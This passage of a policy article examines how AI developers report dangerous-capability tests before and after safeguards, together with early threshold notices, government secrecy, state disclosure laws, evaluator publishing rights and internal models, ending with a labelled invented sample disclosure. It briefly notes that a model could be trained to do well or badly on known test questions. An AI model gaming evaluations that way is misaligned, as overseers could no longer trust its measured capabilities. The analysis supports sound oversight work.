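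The models are old and 39 requests is a small sample, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration than as a safety assessment. The verdicts also depend on where the assessor sets the limit. If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, but if accuracy of up to 80% is acceptable, all four models might be fit for release.

Bowen and colleagues also reviewed what companies had published by early 2025, and found that few reported both kinds of result:

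- OpenAI came closest, with detailed comparisons in its report on o1.
- Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version for weapons risks but didn't say how often it refused. It reported no results with safeguards on.
- Google tested only the version with mitigations, and said that refusals had increased without giving a rate.
- Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which didn't make clear which version it had tested.
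- DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of either kind of test for dangerous abilities.

Outside evaluators mostly tested models with mitigations, perhaps because companies didn't give them anything else.

One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model can't do anything dangerous even without safeguards, its refusal rate hardly matters. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate still shows whether the safeguards would be ready for a stronger model. That is a good reason to run the test, but a weaker reason to delay releasing a harmless model until it's done.

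A more serious worry is that thieves can use the results of tests without safeguards to work out which model is worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues suggest that where publishing details is risky, developers publish only whether the model crossed each threshold and give the full results to a trusted government body, which would then write a public summary. This works only if the government body is willing and able to publish.

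### How 2026 disclosures compare

Companies now publish much more than they did in early 2025, but they still rarely give both results for the same test.

| Disclosure | Closest to "before" | Closest to "after" | Same test for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Exploit scores for Mythos 5; weapons trials with a helpful-only version | How often Fable's safeguards reacted | Not for cyberattacks |
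| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, September | Cyber scores at an access level for defenders; a helpful-only version in biology | Refusals of forbidden cyber requests | On three biology tasks |
| Moonshot on Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | 90.5% on its hacking test | 81% on its hacking test | Yes |

Moonshot's comparison is the easiest to read, because two figures from one test show what a single mitigation achieved. Anthropic's system card has more evidence and assesses inherent and residual risk for known weapons. But readers have to infer Fable's ability to attack software from how often the safeguards react. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate and its exploit scores come from different tests, so combining them wouldn't show how much of Astra's hacking ability a customer could access.

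Developers also still use imprecise wording. Bowen and colleagues complained about undefined phrases such as "without guardrails", and in 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards although it still refused some requests. Developers could fix this by stating how often the tested version refused.

### Early notice

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI posted an early notice that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. The company quoted the threshold, listed the new security measures and said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It gave no test scores or date for a final answer.

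The announcement came 27 days before Astra's release, which gave defenders and officials some time to prepare, though much less than the 71 days that developers needed to fix PHP's flaws. It also gave outside testers a reason to ask for access while OpenAI could still change its plans. The company's public promise to pause unprotected work would have made it harder to resume that work quietly.

Giving notice before a finding is settled has some drawbacks. Thieves can learn about a valuable model from the notice while its developer is still strengthening security. The notice can also serve as advertising, since readers can't check a claim that comes without results. If a company gives notice whenever it sees a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold, about four in five notices should turn out to be wrong. After several false alarms, people may ignore a correct notice.

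Early notice still seems right for a model near the top threshold, because the public can recover from a false alarm more easily than from a surprise. But before announcing anything publicly, the developer should tell the government and make sure the weights are secure. The public notice should give a date for the next update and a rough probability, so that readers can tell a 20% worry from a 90% one.

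### When secrecy is justified

Withholding some information protects people. A description of a software flaw helps attackers until users install the fix, and a detailed account of a biology test could point someone towards the hardest steps in making a weapon. If a developer knew the questions in a classified test, it could train a model to do well or badly on them. Disclosing the level of capability at which officials start to worry might also reveal which government systems they think are vulnerable.

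However, secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Readers only know that the models in the Zero Energy test started with more access than intended because the UK institute disclosed it. If the institute had kept the report secret and missed the error, everyone who relied on the result could have misread it.

#### The unpublished White House framework

Executive Order 14409 classifies the government's cyber benchmark but not the framework for reviewing models before release. On August 3, 2026, a White House official said the framework was finished but declined to describe it. The official reportedly said it was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

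The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework itself, the terms for taking part, the participants' names, and the criteria for giving them access to restricted models, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold.

The complaint is one side's argument, but its account of the costs is persuasive:

- Congress can't properly oversee a programme whose terms and legal basis it hasn't seen.
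- Courts can't review a decision they can't identify.
- A company left out of the programme can't find out why, so it has nothing to appeal against.
- The public can't tell whether officials gave access on merit or as a favour.
- Evaluators who are studying the Hugging Face incident can't know whether the government tests for that kind of failure.

The same problem affects people who fix software. In July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that collects and prioritizes reports of flaws, but did not name any participating companies. Many independent and open-source developers maintain software that everyone else depends on, but Protect Democracy argues that they seem to have no way to become "trusted partners" with early access to models.

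The government has a reasonable case for withholding some of the names, because a list of organisations with a restricted model would show people where to steal access. But this doesn't justify hiding the criteria or the timetable, especially since officials have already shown the framework to selected AI companies. By November the administration had declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

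#### The halt to CAISI's public reports

CAISI was the part of the US government best placed to publish a summary of a model's dangers. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources and identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who told CAISI to pause. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

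There is good evidence that the publications stopped. An Associated Press story from November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had no permanent leader and "has stopped publishing its research". The instruction to stop and the reason for it are less certain, because they depend on the Journal's sources. Even if the halt was meant to last only while officials built the new process, it was still in place three months after they finished the framework.

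The centre may also be losing some of its independence. The White House recently had the centre's officials start reporting informally to one of its own offices, according to the Associated Press story carried as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a description of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

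Some of the criticism comes from the president's own party. In a letter released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked officials to let the centre publish where possible. He supports the NSA's role but argues that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build tests. He points out that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek warned American businesses, most of which couldn't have seen a classified report, about security weaknesses in the company's models.

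The agency could keep its test questions and the most sensitive results classified while publishing its conclusion, how sure it is, and which version of the model it tested. Britain's institute regularly publishes more than that.

### What state law requires

Developers have some legal duties to disclose under California's SB 53 and, from January, New York's RAISE Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, both laws define a frontier model by the same measure of computing power and a large developer by the same revenue level.

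| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | The Department of Financial Services |
| Public report on a new model | Yes | Yes |
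| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No |

Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the duty to report incidents to New York's financial regulator. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections from the final version of the act.

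The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The law does not require results both before and after mitigations, so a company could comply with a summary that doesn't let readers distinguish the model's ability from the effect of its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues note that an early draft of the EU's code of practice went further by asking developers to compare a model's risk with and without mitigations.

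The rules on incidents have a larger gap, because the California Legislature counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign state could apparently steal an extremely dangerous model without triggering the duty to report until somebody was hurt. In late amendments, legislators limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

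A finding that a model has crossed a threshold isn't an incident either, and the public report SB 53 requires was due only at release. The law therefore doesn't seem to have required OpenAI's August announcement about Astra.

California's rule on redactions is better. Developers may remove material from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests because releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries of the reports each year.

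SB 53 also penalises a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. But Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks they scored are often worded so vaguely that it is difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. The median score was 18%.

### What outside evaluators may publish

An evaluator who works inside a company can see evidence that never appears in a system card, but the company usually controls some of what the evaluator can publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

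In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI describes agreements it reached in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Even short delays could matter. Only 27 days passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release, so an evaluator's report held back for a month would have come too late to inform the release decision. Good reasons for a delay, such as an unfixed flaw, rarely apply to the whole report, so an evaluator could publish its conclusion at once and add the sensitive evidence later. The evaluator should also say how long the developer delayed the report and what kind of material it removed, much as SB 53 requires of developers themselves.

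### Models that never leave the company

Most disclosure duties begin when a developer releases a model, but its staff may have used that model for months by then. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of those on sale. The institute supports the administration's AI policies but calls this a loophole in them. Someone who stole an undisclosed model could gain abilities that the government had never tested and defenders had never used.

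The presidential order only partly covers models that developers keep for internal use. Developers can ask about a model still in development, but the early-access period is tied to a planned release to other partners. A company that never intended to release the model could reasonably argue that the period never begins. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Joe O'Brien points out that some developers may keep their best models for their own research. He wants the benchmark to cover powerful internal models whatever the company plans to do with them.

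California comes closer to closing the gap. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But if internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, a developer could start using a model internally and release it before the next quarterly summary.

The America First Policy Institute proposes extending the voluntary framework to undisclosed models, requiring companies to give the government access to them, or having companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their most capable internal models. The reports could include test scores, security weaknesses and how much computing power the models use.

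Regular reporting looks like the best start, because it would take developers little effort and would show officials when they need access. A report triggered by a new high score would be better still, since a dangerous ability may appear the day after a monthly report. The public needs less detail about internal models, but a developer could still say how long its staff had used a model before release and what precautions it took.

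### A specimen disclosure

A developer could cover most of this on about one page. The model, the tests and all the numbers below are invented.

#### Larch 3: national security findings, March 2, 2027

| Finding | Details |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The developer cannot rule out that Larch 3 is above its threshold, and puts the chance at 35%. It is applying the stronger protections. |
| Cyber threshold | Working exploits for unknown flaws in at least 5 of 10 named, fully updated products, for up to $5,000 each and with no human help after the start. |
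| Reasoning | Larch 3 succeeded against 4 products. In 2 others it found a flaw but used up the budget before it had a working exploit. |
| Biology | Below the threshold for novel weapons, with a 3% chance that this is wrong. The developer is treating Larch 3 as above the threshold for known weapons. |

| Test | Best open-weight model | Larch 3, helpful-only version | Larch 3 product, ordinary requests | Larch 3 product, skilled testers using jailbreaks |
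|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products exploited, out of 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyber range runs completed, out of 20 | 3 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Virology troubleshooting (experts average 30%) | 34% | 52% | 2% | 9% |

| Subject | Details |
|---|---|
| Test conditions | The helpful-only version refused 1% of tasks. The models had no internet access, and nobody defended the range. With 20 runs, a score of zero is consistent with a true success rate of up to 14%. |
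| Safeguards | Six paid testers spent 400 hours trying to get past them. They found two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. |
| Residual risk | Low for the public product. Anyone who stole the weights could reach at least the helpful-only results. The developer puts the chance of theft within a year at 2%, with low confidence. |
| Internal use | 900 employees have had access since January 12, 49 days before this notice. |
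| Outside check | An independent evaluator had the helpful-only version for 12 days. It agrees about biology but puts the cyber chance at 50%. The developer removed 180 words from its report, all about unfixed flaws, and asked for no delay. |
| Withheld | The names of the affected products, whose makers received details on February 20. The developer will publish the names by May 21. It has shared the biology questions only with government testers. |
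| Release | 40 vetted organisations get a version with fewer cyber safeguards on March 9. General sale starts on March 30 with all safeguards on. |
| Next update | April 30, after a repeat of the product test with fresh products. Success against 5 or more would change the cyber finding to "above the threshold". |
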